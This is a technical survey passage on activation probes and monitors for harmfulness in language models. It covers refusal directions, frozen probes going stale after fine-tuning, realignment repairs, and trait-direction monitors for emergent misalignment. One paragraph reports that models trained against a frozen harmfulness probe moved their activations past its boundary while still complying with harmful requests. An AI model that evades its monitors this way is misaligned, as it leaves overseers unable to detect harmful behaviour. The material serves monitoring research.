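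The poster built a direction from 15 pairs of phrases, such as "I can't" and "Of course", in nine models ranging from an 82-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 8B. To test it, the poster wrote 20 sets of four texts that varied in register and harmful content. In one set, two texts ask for a tutorial on making a bomb or a candle, and the other two describe bombs or candles without asking for anything. Partial η², the share of variation that a factor explains once the other factor is set aside, was 0.64 for register and 0.08 for harmful content. In 77% of the sets, the harmless version scored higher than the harmful one. A second direction, built from pairs of harmful and harmless commands, also responded mainly to register.

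The experiment shows that a direction built from refusals and agreements can mostly detect grammar, but not that the refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues does. They derived theirs from requests, at a specific token, whereas the poster averaged activations over all tokens, which dilutes the effect of changing a single word. A true refusal direction should also respond somewhat to register, since a model wouldn't be expected to refuse a statement that asks for nothing. A direction that varies mainly with register might still separate harmful from harmless commands.

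Register can't easily explain the answers to the harm question, because the wording of the request stays the same and only the steering changes. The forum experiment included no steering, and it mainly shows that test sets should contain harmful and harmless text in both registers.

### When harmfulness directions appear in training

Olmo 3 7B is useful for studying how these directions develop because the Allen Institute for AI publishes checkpoints saved during the model's training. In an exploratory, unreviewed report, Maruyama and Pace examined 39 of these checkpoints, from the untrained network to the finished chatbot. They computed difference-of-means directions for seven kinds of harm at layer 15, comparing prompts from BeaverTails with Alpaca instructions.

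The probe's AUROC was already about 0.9 in the untrained network. An untrained network can't represent harm, so the probe must have relied on words that differ between the datasets. When a language model rewrote the test prompts with different vocabulary, the AUROC at early checkpoints fell to between 0.6 and 0.8, then rose over training. With the cleaned prompts from *False Sense of Security*, which replace the harmful content with harmless content but keep the sentence structure, the AUROC in the untrained network fell to between 0.5 and 0.7.

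A representation is more clearly stable if a direction from one checkpoint works at others. Directions from steps 1,000 and 10,000 worked during pretraining, the initial phase of learning to predict text, but did much worse after the later training that turns the model into a chatbot. Directions from about step 80,000 onward worked both before and after that training. Those from about step 100,000 onward could also steer the finished chatbot, but the ones taken before chatbot training did so only modestly. The steering test covered six checkpoints, so the timing of this change is approximate.

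Adding a late direction could raise the chatbot's refusal rate from about 32% to nearly 100%, but subtracting it lowered the rate only slightly. Harmfulness seems to be one of several causes of refusal. The directions for different harms never merged into one. Those for violence, drugs and crime stayed close together, while the one for privacy violations stayed apart.

Around the end of pretraining, the directions changed most during the first stage of chatbot training, and by almost the same amount for all kinds of harm. The average position of harmless prompts moved in step with that of harmful prompts throughout training, so much of the movement was a general change in the model's activations rather than in what it represents about harm.

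### Readings under negation

If a probe detects what a sentence claims, its reading should change when "not" reverses the meaning. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2026) tested this in 16 models with 110 million to 9 billion parameters. It used pairs of harmful and safe statements, such as "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields". In another dataset, the two statements in each pair differed only by a negation. The word "not" occurred in about half of the harmful statements and about half of the safe ones, so a probe couldn't distinguish them by detecting that word alone.

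Their probe learns without labels. It sees each statement followed by "Yes" and by "No", and the fitting procedure looks for scores *p* that are confident and add up to about 1 across the two versions. For a safe statement and its harmful opposite, the team then calculated a contradiction index,

CI = *p*(safe, Yes)·*p*(harmful, Yes) + *p*(safe, No)·*p*(harmful, No).

The index is high if a statement and its opposite both get high scores with "Yes". It is 0.5 if all four scores are 0.5, and 0 if the separation is perfect.

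The probe separated harmful from safe statements much better in larger models. It reached 75% accuracy in 28% of the layers of models with at least 2 billion parameters, but in only 1.6% of the layers of smaller ones. Instruction-tuned models gave more consistent readings than their base versions. In larger models, the contradiction index differed by an average of only 0.07 between negated and reworded pairs, but by 0.32 when "not" was replaced with the meaningless string "ttt". These probes therefore respond to the meaning of the negation, not just to an extra word.

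Even so, consistency was moderate, with a median index of 0.41 across large-model layers that had at least 75% accuracy. Symmetric scores of about 0.71 and 0.29 would give that value, whereas firm agreement with one statement and rejection of the other would give scores near 1 and 0. The sign of the probe is also arbitrary, because replacing every *p* with 1 − *p* fits equally well if the scores are consistent. Without labels, the probe therefore can't show whether a model favours the safe or the harmful statements. The test also uses claims rather than requests, so a model could give perfectly consistent readings and still help with a cyberattack.

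### Unsafe actions by agents

An AI agent can cause harm without any message that sounds harmful, for example by paying an invoice that a user asked it to check. In *Agent Safety from Within*, Jiao and Anderson (2026) tested whether activations reveal such cases. They studied trajectories, which are records of agents' instructions, tool calls and results.

They gave the trajectories to guard models, which are language models trained to label text safe or unsafe. To isolate unsafe tool use, they took pairs with identical messages and final actions, but one version lacked some information in the description of the tool the agent called. The guards' own outputs ranked the unsafe version higher no more often than chance. A difference-of-means direction inside the same models ranked up to 94% of the pairs correctly, and one in ordinary language models up to 98%. When the researchers made the same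 change to a tool that the agent never called, accuracy fell to near chance, so the direction wasn't just detecting missing text. It might still detect an incomplete description of the tool in use rather than danger.

The direction for unsafe tool use was almost perpendicular to the one for harmful content. Directions estimated from separate halves of the pairs for the same risk had cosines of up to 0.81 in a Qwen model and 0.87 in a Llama model, so unstable estimates don't explain the difference. A probe trained on harmful requests may therefore miss an agent that uses its tools dangerously.

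A linear probe on Qwen3-4B, trained on six benchmarks of agent behaviour, reached an average macro-F1 (the mean of the F1 scores for safe and unsafe trajectories) of 80.7%, compared with 62.3% for the best guard. When the researchers left each benchmark out of training in turn, the linear probe scored 62.6% and the best guard 61.1%, so nearly all of the probe's advantage depended on training on similar data. A more complex probe that combined several layers reached 65.7%.

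In these experiments, a separate model with fixed weights read completed trajectories. The results show that such a model can represent the danger in an agent's actions, but not that the agent itself represented the danger when it chose them. Showing that would require recording the agent's own activations as it worked.

### Representing harm and acting safely

A model represents that a request is harmful if its activations distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones and its later computation uses the distinction. It is disposed to act safely if, across the range of requests it might receive, it would refuse or otherwise avoid doing harm. A model can have either property without the other. BERT separated safe from unsafe prompts about finance with an F1 of about 0.95, although it doesn't write answers and so can't refuse. A model that refused every request would never help anyone do harm,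 even if it couldn't tell which requests were harmful.

A simple formula shows how the two can come apart in one model. Suppose a model refuses whenever

*ah* + *c* > 0,

where *h* is its reading for harmfulness, *a* is how strongly that reading affects the decision, and *c* stands for everything else, including habits of politeness and pressure from the user. With *a* = 1 and *c* = −1, a request with *h* = 2 gives 1, and the model refuses. If fine-tuning lowers *c* to −3, the same request gives −1, and the model complies. It would also comply if *c* stayed at −1 and *a* fell to 0.4. A probe for harmfulness reads 2 in all three cases.

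## Reading an updated model with a probe fitted before the update

The refusal formula above assumed that the probe still measured *h* correctly after fine-tuning. This assumption is often false because fine-tuning changes the activations the probe reads.

A probe can be fitted once, frozen, and applied to each later version of a model, but a drop in its score can have more than one cause. Suppose a frozen probe for harmful requests had an AUROC of 0.95 on the original model and has 0.75 on the fine-tuned one. The fine-tuned model may have stopped distinguishing harmful from harmless requests, or it may distinguish them as well as before but in a different direction or position. In the second case, the activations have drifted and the probe is stale, so the drop of 0.20 is not evidence about the model's safety.

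### Comparing frozen and retrained probes

To find out which has happened, researchers record the updated model's activations for labelled prompts, fit a new probe to them, and test both probes on the same held-out prompts. If *A* stands for AUROC, the share of the loss that retraining recovers is

(*A*_retrained − *A*_frozen) / (*A*_before − *A*_frozen).

In the example, if a retrained probe reaches an AUROC of 0.94, it recovers 95% of the loss, so the old probe was stale. If it reaches only 0.76, it recovers 5%, so a linear probe can no longer find most of the information at that layer.

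| Frozen probe | Retrained probe | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| As good as before | As good as before | The property is still readable in the old direction |
| Worse | As good as before | Representational drift; the frozen probe is stale |
| Worse | Equally bad | The model has lost the property, or encodes it in a form or layer that the probe can't read |
| Worse | Partly recovered | Drift combined with some real loss |
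| As good as before | Better | The property has become easier to read, and the frozen probe misses the gain |

A retrained probe might do well even on a model that no longer represents harm, since probes on an untrained network reached an AUROC of about 0.9 for harmfulness just from differences in wording. To count as good evidence that the model still represents harm, a retrained probe should outperform a text-only classifier by about as much as the original probe did.

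*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) reports both kinds of result in small language models. One training method pushed a model's activations toward a simplified reconstruction of themselves. Retrained probes then lost accuracy too. The information had gone, but an ordinary performance test would not have revealed this, because the model still predicted text as well as before.

When Dingeto continued a model's training, the accuracy of frozen probes fell almost to chance within 1,500 steps, but the information was intact. He recovered the original accuracy in all nine cases with an affine map, which multiplies the new activations by a matrix and adds a constant shift. Rotation alone recovered about half of the lost accuracy, because the activations had also stretched or skewed, which a rotation can't undo.

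### The same behaviour from different activations

Training can change a network's activations without changing what the network does. Suppose a layer produces **h** and the next layer multiplies it by a weight matrix *W*. If training replaces **h** with *A***h**, where *A* is an invertible matrix, and *W* with *WA*⁻¹, the product stays the same, because *WA*⁻¹*A***h** = *W***h**.

In the earlier two-dimensional example, harmful prompts averaged (3, 1), harmless ones averaged (1, 1), and the probe was *s* = 2*x*₁ − 4. If *A* swaps the two coordinates, harmful prompts now average (1, 3) and harmless ones stay at (1, 1). The old probe gives both averages a score of −2. The next layer's weights have been swapped to match, so its output is the same as before.

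*Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) shows this in deep linear networks, which consist only of matrix multiplications. The researchers let the weights drift at random among settings that compute the same function. A linear decoder fitted at the start quickly lost accuracy, although the network's outputs never changed. Language models contain other operations that rule out some of these weight changes, so they have less freedom to drift this way.

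Lee and Kondor prove a related result about a language model's last layer in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*. If two models give every possible output the same score on every input, then under mild conditions an invertible affine map connects their final activations. Every linear probe on one model's final activations then has an exact counterpart on the other's. Fine-tuning usually changes behaviour at least slightly, and most probes read earlier layers, so the theorem applies only approximately to an updated model. But it shows why an old probe's failure on an updated model is not, by itself, evidence that the model has degraded.

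### Rotation and shift

Drift can change a probe's ranking of prompts, its threshold, or both. In the original two-dimensional example, with its boundary at *x*₁ = 2, suppose an update rotates the line between the averages by 30° around its midpoint. The averages are still 2 apart, but the probe measures only the horizontal distance, which is now

2 cos 30° ≈ 1.73,

or 87% of the original separation. At 60° half of it would remain, and at 90° nothing.

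To see what this does to AUROC, suppose each group's scores follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) with the same spread, and the averages lie *d* spreads apart. Then

AUROC = Φ(*d*/√2),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *z*. With a spread of 1 in *x*₁, the rotation lowers *d* from 2 to 1.73 and AUROC from 0.92 to 0.89.

Now suppose the update doesn't change the direction but lowers *x*₁ by 1.5 for every prompt. Harmful prompts then average 1.5 and harmless ones −0.5. Every score falls by 3, so the ranking and the AUROC stay the same. But the average harmful prompt now scores −1, so the probe classifies it as harmless.

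| | AUROC | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.92 | 84% | 16% |
| After a 30° rotation | 0.89 | 81% | 19% |
| After a shift of −1.5 | 0.92 | 31% | 0.6% |

The shift does far more damage to a working monitor, but someone who checked only the AUROC would miss it. Moving the boundary to *x*₁ = 0.5 would fully repair the monitor. The fall in the average score could also mislead anyone who measures degradation by movement along a direction, because harmless prompts moved just as far as harmful ones.

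A probe fitted before an update can misread the updated model if training rewarded the model for satisfying that probe. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that when models were trained against a frozen harmfulness probe, their activations moved across the probe's boundary, but the models still complied with harmful requests.

### Frozen probes after twelve kinds of update

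The largest test of frozen probes is Duan's *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, published in June 2026. It used Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B in their instruction-tuned versions and four monitors, each a logistic-regression probe for a different property:

- harmful requests, with prompts from a public moderation dataset
- private information, such as personal details in the text
- high-stakes situations, with synthetic prompts built from matched templates
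- "refusal-compliance", which separates the safe from the unsafe prompts in XSTest.

The last monitor's labels record whether a prompt is unsafe, not whether the model refuses, so despite its name it is a second harmfulness monitor with harder examples.

Duan read the activation at the last token of the prompt, in chat format, at six layers. For each layer he fitted five probes on different random samples of the training data. He then applied these probes, unchanged, to updated versions of the models. Five of the twelve updates were forms of quantization. Three were LoRA adapters, trained on general instructions, on refusals and on removing private information, and three more were the same adapters merged into the model's weights. The last was QLoRA, which trains an adapter on top of a model already quantized to 4 bits.

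Three of the quantized versions didn't exist for Gemma, which left 2,520 cells, Duan's term for combinations of model, monitor, update, layer and probe. Before the full run, he decided to count a fall in AUROC of 0.05 or more as a big drop and a final AUROC below 0.70 as a failure.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Big drops | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, standard 8-bit and 4-bit | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
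| Quantization, other weight-only methods | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.75% |

The contrast between quantization and fine-tuning is large and appears in both models. Duan suggests this is because quantization is meant to preserve the model's function, while fine-tuning has no such constraint. The near-identical results for LoRA and merged LoRA are expected, since both apply the same change to the weights. They confirm that how an operator serves the adapter makes no difference, but they add little evidence about fine-tuning.

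The 2,520 cells come from only 21 updated models, and results from neighbouring layers or overlapping training samples are not independent. The percentages are therefore less certain than the study's confidence intervals suggest. As a partial check, Duan trained the safety adapter with three random seeds, and the median change in AUROC varied by at most 0.024.

Across all the updates, including quantization, the private information monitor had big drops in 57% of cells, compared with 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high stakes and 8% for XSTest. Two of the seven fine-tuning updates had trained the model to handle private information differently, which may explain part of the 57%. But training on refusals did little harm to the XSTest monitor, so retraining a behaviour doesn't always make the related probe stale.

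Some of this spread comes from the AUROC scale. The median AUROC before the updates was 0.993 for XSTest and 0.848 for private information. By the formula above, a fall of 0.05 from these medians means losing about 36% of the separation between the groups for XSTest but only 19% for private information. The same amount of drift could therefore count as a big drop for one monitor but not the other.

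AUROC also understated the losses at strict thresholds. The high-stakes monitor lost a median of 0.014 in AUROC but 12 percentage points of recall at a false-positive rate of 1%.

Duan fitted new probes to the updated activations in 42 cells to test whether the information had survived. The new probes recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost AUROC. Most of the losses in those cells were therefore drift, although a few cells could have lost information without much effect on the median.

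Duan trained models to predict which probes will go stale, using information available before the update, such as the layer, the monitor and the distance between the two groups of activations. These models ranked the cells better than simple averages over similar cells did, even for types of update that were missing from their training data. For a language model missing from the training data, the improvement was too small to meet the criterion he had set in advance. The predictions can help decide which probes to check first, but they can't replace checking.

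### Repairing a stale probe without labels

Retraining a probe needs labelled prompts, which may be expensive or confidential. If the old model is still available, there is a cheaper repair. One runs the same unlabelled prompts through both versions and looks for a matrix *A* that turns each new activation **h**′ into something close to the old activation **h**, for instance by minimising

Σ ‖*A***h**′ᵢ − **h**ᵢ‖².

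The frozen probe then reads *A***h**′ instead of **h**′. One map for each layer serves every probe at that layer.

Duan tested this in 216 cells. In 105 of them the probe hadn't lost enough accuracy to need a repair, and realignment repaired the probe in all the other 111. Random rotations and maps fitted to mismatched pairs of activations made the probes much worse, so the success depended on pairing the two models' activations on the same prompt.

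The definition of "repaired" is lenient, however. A probe qualifies if it regains half of the AUROC it lost or exceeds 0.70, so one that fell from 0.95 to 0.60 would count as repaired at 0.71, after regaining less than a third of its loss. Most of the actual results were much better. Realignment brought the monitor for private information to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates, and the one for harmful requests to between 0.954 and 0.958, compared with 0.951.

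Realignment makes a probe useful again for filtering requests, but it can hide the changes an evaluator wants to measure. If fine-tuning weakens the model's internal signal for every harmful request, a map fitted to reproduce the old activations will scale the probe's scores back up to their old values, even though the model's later layers still receive the weaker signal.

### Rotated directions, similar accuracy

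Tsatsos's October 2026 study seems to contradict these results, because frozen probes still worked after the models had been trained much more heavily. He fitted probes to four base models, which have learned to predict text but not yet to act as chatbots. These were Llama-3.1-8B and the Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. He then applied each probe unchanged to two models built from the same base, the developer's own chat model and a reasoning model that DeepSeek had made by distillation, fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 examples curated with its larger model R1.

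The probes read the average activation over the last eight tokens of a prompt, given as plain text without a chat template. Tsatsos trained them on XSTest and always tested them on a type of prompt that he had left out of training along with its contrasting type. For example, a probe tested on harmless uses of "kill" was trained without those prompts or the matching violent requests.

He also calculated the difference-of-means direction for unsafe and safe prompts in each model. Distillation rotated this direction by 30° to 35°, and the developers' training rotated it by 17° to 34°. Yet the frozen probes' AUROC on XSTest changed by only −0.011 to +0.027, from initial values of 0.88 to 0.93. On OR-Bench, a benchmark not used in training, it changed by −0.015 to +0.053.

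The size of the rotation didn't predict the change in AUROC. Distillation also rotated directions unrelated to safety. Tsatsos built 38 of these from labels such as whether a prompt begins with "How", and they rotated by similar amounts.

The frozen probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation available in the distilled models, more than the 82% to 86% expected if a rotation of 30° to 35° were the only cause of loss. Part of the rotation may have been perpendicular to the probe's weights, where it has no effect on the score. The expected range also comes from the cosine rule, which assumes that both groups spread equally in all directions, and real activations don't. Because there were only four model families, Tsatsos treats the difference as exploratory.

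In all eight successors, a retrained probe scored 0.006 to 0.033 higher than the frozen one, because the successors separated safe from unsafe prompts slightly better than the base models did. This is the last case in the table of outcomes.

Much of what survived the updates may be the probes' sensitivity to alarming language, because their lead over a text-only classifier could be very small outside XSTest. On the base models, the probes at their default threshold flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's prompts that sound harmful but are benign, compared with at most 3% of ordinary instructions.

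On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of these benign prompts, although the AUROC had changed by at most 0.042. This resembles the shift in the two-dimensional example, but toward the harmful side. With the old threshold, the monitor would have been considerably worse after the update, even though it ranked prompts about as well as before.

Thresholds also failed when only the dataset changed. On the same base models, a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught between 19% and 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. A drop in alarms after an update could therefore come from a change in users' requests, so comparing alarms before and after the update requires a fixed set of prompts.

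Tsatsos didn't include models trained by reinforcement learning alone. In a preliminary run, their activations had barely changed, with a cosine of at least 0.9998 between old and new. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) did find a rotation after GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. Probes separated reasoning from memorisation almost perfectly before and after GRPO, but the researchers had fitted a new probe to each version. The result therefore shows that the information survived, but leaves open whether the old probe would still have worked.

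### Describing activations by their angles

Another approach is to give the probe inputs that drift affects less. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, pick a few hundred reference prompts, called anchors. They replace each activation **h** with a list of its angles to the anchors' activations **a**ⱼ:

*r*ⱼ = arccos(**h**·**a**ⱼ / (‖**h**‖ ‖**a**ⱼ‖)).

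A linear probe then reads this list. If an update rotates the whole activation space about the origin, all the angles stay the same once one records the anchors again in the updated model, but a shift changes them. For example, the angle between (3, 1) and (1, 1) is 27°, but it becomes 83° after both points move 1.5 to the left.

The "global" version of the method joins the activations from several layers into one long list before computing the angles, while the "local" version uses a single layer. To test both on updated models, Bakker and Louizos trained probes on XSTest with Qwen2.5 models of 3 and 7 billion parameters, then fine-tuned the models on 256 or 512 examples to refuse harmful requests. The table gives the average loss in AUROC across the fine-tuning runs, multiplied by 100.

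| Probe | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, one layer | 8.0 to 9.8 | 4.8 to 8.1 |
| Angles, one layer | 4.0 to 7.4 | 6.5 to 13.0 |
| Angles, six layers joined | 3.3 to 4.2 | 0.1 to 1.2 |

The global probes clearly lasted better, but probably not because rotation leaves angles unchanged. These results used anchor activations from the original model. When the researchers recorded the anchors again after the update, as the argument about rotation requires, the global probes did about as well in some cases and worse in others. On the larger model, angles from a single layer did worse than ordinary activations. Much of the benefit may come from combining six layers, so a fairer comparison would be with an ordinary probe on the same six layers.

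### Moving a probe to an unrelated model

The angles are mainly meant to let a probe work on a different model, even one with longer activations or more layers. Standard probes can't do this. When Bakker and Louizos moved standard probes for trivia questions between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, the probes performed at chance, even though the two models have the same number of layers and activations of the same length.

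Probes based on angles transferred well for many tasks. A probe for unsafe answers to prompts from the BeaverTails dataset had an AUROC of 0.95 on the model it was fitted on and 0.86 on others. But a probe that predicted whether a solution to a mathematics problem would be correct scored only 0.52 on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. A new probe fitted on that model scored 0.79, so the information was present but the transferred probe did not detect it.

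Lee and Kondor transfer probes between models by matching the models' activations on the same unlabelled prompts. This is similar to realignment, but they match only the directions that a set of 11 probes reads. Monitors transferred from a Qwen model to Mistral-7B reached an AUROC of 0.93 for toxicity. For jailbreaks, the AUROC fell from 0.97 on the Qwen model to 0.67 on Mistral-7B.

Matching only those directions can also reveal when the set doesn't cover a new probe. When Lee and Kondor built the set without a probe for privacy violations, a privacy probe transferred with an AUROC of about 0.68, compared with at least 0.93 when they matched the full activations. They regard the lower figure as a useful warning that the set doesn't cover privacy. For someone who only needs a working monitor, matching the full activations was better in this case.

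Probe transfer between unrelated models, such as Llama and Mistral, provides a comparison because an updated model normally stays much closer to its predecessor than those two are to each other. It doesn't measure degradation, since neither model is an earlier version of the other.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

The choice of monitor explains much of the apparent conflict between Duan and Tsatsos. Both used XSTest, and their results on it roughly agree. In Duan, 50 of the 630 XSTest cells had big drops. Even if all 50 came from fine-tuning, they would make up 12% of the fine-tuned XSTest cells, far below the 43% to 54% for all monitors together. Tsatsos didn't test a monitor for private information, where most of the damage occurred.

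The token position a probe reads may also matter. Duan read the last token of a chat-formatted prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations mostly reflect whether the model will refuse. Fine-tuning a chatbot is likely to change the activations there. Tsatsos averaged eight tokens of plain text, which avoids the chat template and smooths out changes at any one token. In Duan's small check of 12 cells, probes on the model's response lost 0.082 in AUROC, compared with 0.030 for probes on the prompt. Position can therefore make a difference, but nobody has tested this explanation by applying both methods to the same updated models.

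The choice of layer is a less likely cause. Duan counted all six layers, while Tsatsos chose the best layer using the training prompts. But when Tsatsos tried every layer with a simpler difference-of-means probe, the largest loss was 0.030.

The amount of training doesn't explain the difference either. Distillation on 800,000 examples left the probes' AUROC almost unchanged, whereas standard probes lost 5 to 10 points after Bakker and Louizos trained on a few hundred examples. What the training changes seems to matter more than the number of examples. Training on refusals directly changes how a model responds to harmful requests, while the distilled models mainly learned to reason at length.

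However, this doesn't explain why Duan's XSTest monitor mostly kept working after training on refusals. In his repair test, its median loss was at most 0.010 for each of three updates. On Qwen2.5-7B, the only model both studies used, Bakker and Louizos found average losses of 0.048 to 0.081. Part of the gap may come from comparing averages with medians, because a few badly affected layers can raise the average loss but barely change the median. The studies also used different refusal data, so differences in training could explain the rest.

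A frozen probe can fail even when the model's weights haven't changed. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) trained a probe on activations recorded under one prompt and applied it to activations recorded under other prompts adapted to the same task. Its F1 score fell from 0.77–0.83 to 0.16–0.73. Padding the original prompt to the same length caused a similar drop, so the meaning of the new instructions wasn't the only cause. A probe used to detect decline over a long conversation may likewise become less accurate just because the text is longer. To control for this, one can take the same reading after neutral text of equal length.

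## Measuring degradation from activations

If a frozen probe still works after an update, the model still represents the property in much the same way, but the model may have become worse. To measure a decline, researchers compare two versions of the model on the same prompts. They also need to know how much the versions can differ when nothing relevant has changed.

### Movement along a direction

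The measurement needs a reference version of the model, a fixed set of prompts and a direction **d** of length 1. Researchers run both versions on every prompt, record the activations at the same layer and token, and average them. If **m**_ref and **m**_new are the two averages, the movement along **d** is

Δ = (**m**_new − **m**_ref)·**d**.

As with a probe's score, movement perpendicular to **d** leaves this reading unchanged.

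The choice of reference model matters because harmless fine-tuning also moves activations. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on correct medical advice and, separately, on subtly harmful advice. Training on correct advice didn't make the model's behaviour less aligned, but it shifted a reading for power-seeking about twice as much as the harmful content did beyond that. If both shifts were in the same direction, a comparison with the original model would make the harmful content's effect look about three times as large as it was. Kaplan therefore used the model trained on correct advice as the reference, since it had seen the same questions and had the same amount of training.

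### Null tests, noise floors and dose series

A null test compares two measurements of something that hasn't changed, so the true difference is zero. Kaplan collected two independent sets of answers from each of 40 model configurations. On questions about self-interest, the two sets typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, as expected by chance.

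Activations need a different null test. Repeating a measurement of the same model's activations at the end of a fixed prompt gives the same numbers apart from rounding, so it isn't a useful test. Researchers can instead fine-tune the same model twice on the same data, changing only the random seed, which controls the chance elements of training. The difference between the two results helps establish the noise floor, which is how much activations move without the kind of change researchers want to detect.

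Kaplan expressed this as a share of the full shift, the movement between the version trained only on correct advice and the one trained only on harmful advice. Two seeds differed by up to about 20% of the full shift on some traits, whereas resampling the test prompts changed the readings by only 1% to 3%. Independent sources of variation add up as squares, so if one treats these figures as standard deviations, the total is about

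√(20² + 2²) ≈ 20.1.

Adding prompts would hardly reduce this error, but adding training runs would. An error estimate based only on the prompts would be about a tenth of the right size. Kaplan had very few pairs of runs, so the noise floor is uncertain.

A result of "no change" should state how large a change could have gone unnoticed. In a two-sided test at the 5% level, the smallest change that researchers would detect 80% of the time is 2.8 standard errors. If the standard error for comparing two single runs is 20% of the full shift, that smallest change is 56% of the full shift. Four runs of each version would halve it to 28%.

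A dose series tests the reading against known, increasing amounts of damage. Kaplan kept the training set at 6,000 medical questions and replaced a growing share of the correct answers with harmful ones. A useful reading should rise with the dose, and the lowest dose at which it clearly exceeds the noise floor shows how sensitive it is. At 25% harmful answers, for example, the power-seeking reading had moved by 20% of its full shift, hardly more than the 16% difference between two seeds.

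### Trait directions during fine-tuning

Researchers have mostly used such readings to detect changes in disposition. In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which Kaplan describes as directions that distinguish responses showing a trait, such as malice, from responses that don't. Movement along one of these directions during fine-tuning suggests that the trait has become stronger or weaker.

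In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) combined directions for seven traits to detect emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow training on a narrow task. The traits were honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they wrote five system prompts that express it and five that contradict it, and paired each prompt with 30 questions. They read the activations just before the model would begin its answer, which gave 150 for each side. The trait's direction is the difference between the two sides' mean activations, scaled to length 1. The team found all seven directions in the original model and kept them fixed.

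Every ten training steps, the researchers ran 115 prompts that don't mention the traits and measured how far the model's activations had moved along each direction. They divided each measurement by the length of the original model's average activation, because typical lengths differ about 80-fold between models. A predictor then used the seven numbers to estimate how often the model would give misaligned answers. The researchers excluded incoherent answers and refusals, and counted a checkpoint as dangerous if GPT-4o judged more than 6% of its remaining answers to a standard set of questions to be misaligned.

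The team fitted the predictor on four kinds of fine-tuning data: insecure code, harmful medical advice, ordinary mathematics, and a mostly harmless mixture that included some compliance with harmful requests. It held out three others: risky financial advice, subtly wrong professional advice, and number sequences with sinister associations. The held-out data produced 468 checkpoints across three seeds and four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and 217 of those checkpoints were dangerous.

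| Input to the predictor | Type of predictor | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven trait readings | Random forest | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| Seven trait readings | Linear | 16.6% | 21.1% | 0.936 |
| "Evil" persona vector | Linear | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| Main direction of movement | Random forest | 18.9% | 4.8% | 0.939 |
| Total size of movement | Random forest | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
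| Training loss | Random forest | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |

Each trait reading is linear, but the best result depends on a random forest, which combines many decision trees and can represent nonlinear relationships. A weighted sum of the same seven readings did much worse. The choice of directions also mattered. A random forest using seven style directions, such as formality and humour, missed 36.9% of the dangerous checkpoints, and one using seven random directions missed 43.9%.

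Most of the movement during fine-tuning lay along a single combination of the seven directions, which accounted for 78.6% of the variation between runs. The distance a model moved along this combination wasn't enough to detect degradation. Two fine-tuned versions of a Llama model had moved equally far, but one gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and the other 29.2%.

The full pattern also helped separate harmful from harmless training. The team fine-tuned the models on either dangerous or harmless answers to the same questions about extreme sports, a topic missing from the calibration data. In the Llama model, harmless training moved the readings 72% as far as dangerous training did. Even so, across the four models the monitor flagged only 0.9% of the safe checkpoints and missed 6.2% of the dangerous ones. Kaplan's power-seeking reading alone could not make this distinction without a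 matched harmless fine-tune.

The individual readings are harder to interpret. Nghiem and colleagues treat the seven traits as a joint set of coordinates and not as separate measures of honesty, sycophancy and so on. The traits that contributed most differed widely between models. Movement along the honesty direction therefore doesn't establish that a model has begun to lie more often.

The main test was also easier than the phrase "held-out data" suggests. The number sequences didn't make these models misaligned, so all the dangerous runs came from the two kinds of bad advice, and the predictor had already learned from bad medical advice. When the team later removed every harmful-advice dataset from an enlarged calibration set, the monitor missed 7.6% of the dangerous checkpoints, and when the team also removed the extreme-sports data, it missed 68.0%. The monitor seems to need examples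 of fine-tuning that produced misalignment, though not necessarily on the same subject.

The monitor's calibration worsened when the training method changed. The team had fitted the monitor on LoRA runs. On runs that fine-tuned all the weights, its AUROC was still 0.92 to 0.93, but it missed over 21% of the dangerous checkpoints. The monitor also failed on runs that began from an already misaligned model, because it measures distance from the starting point and works only if that starting point is sound.

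### Whether the reading moves before behaviour

In the 24 dangerous runs, the monitor raised its alarm before the model's answers crossed the 6% threshold in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in four. The average lead was 0.4 training steps, with checkpoints ten steps apart. This is expected because the team had fitted the predictor to the misalignment rate at the same checkpoint, not at a later one. The monitor's practical advantage is that, once calibrated, it needs no written answers and no judge, so developers can run it often and keep the tests that do need them for checkpoints it flags.

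Parekh (2026), in *CANARY*, claims a lead of a different kind, in the dose and not in time. According to this claim, activations reveal harmful examples in the training data when the share is still too small to affect the model's answers. The method isn't a linear probe. For each prompt *x*, it takes the shift in the activation between the base model and the fine-tuned one, Δ**h**(*x*), and passes it through a filter *F*. The score is the squared length of what remains:

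*S*(*x*) = ‖*F*(Δ**h**(*x*))‖².

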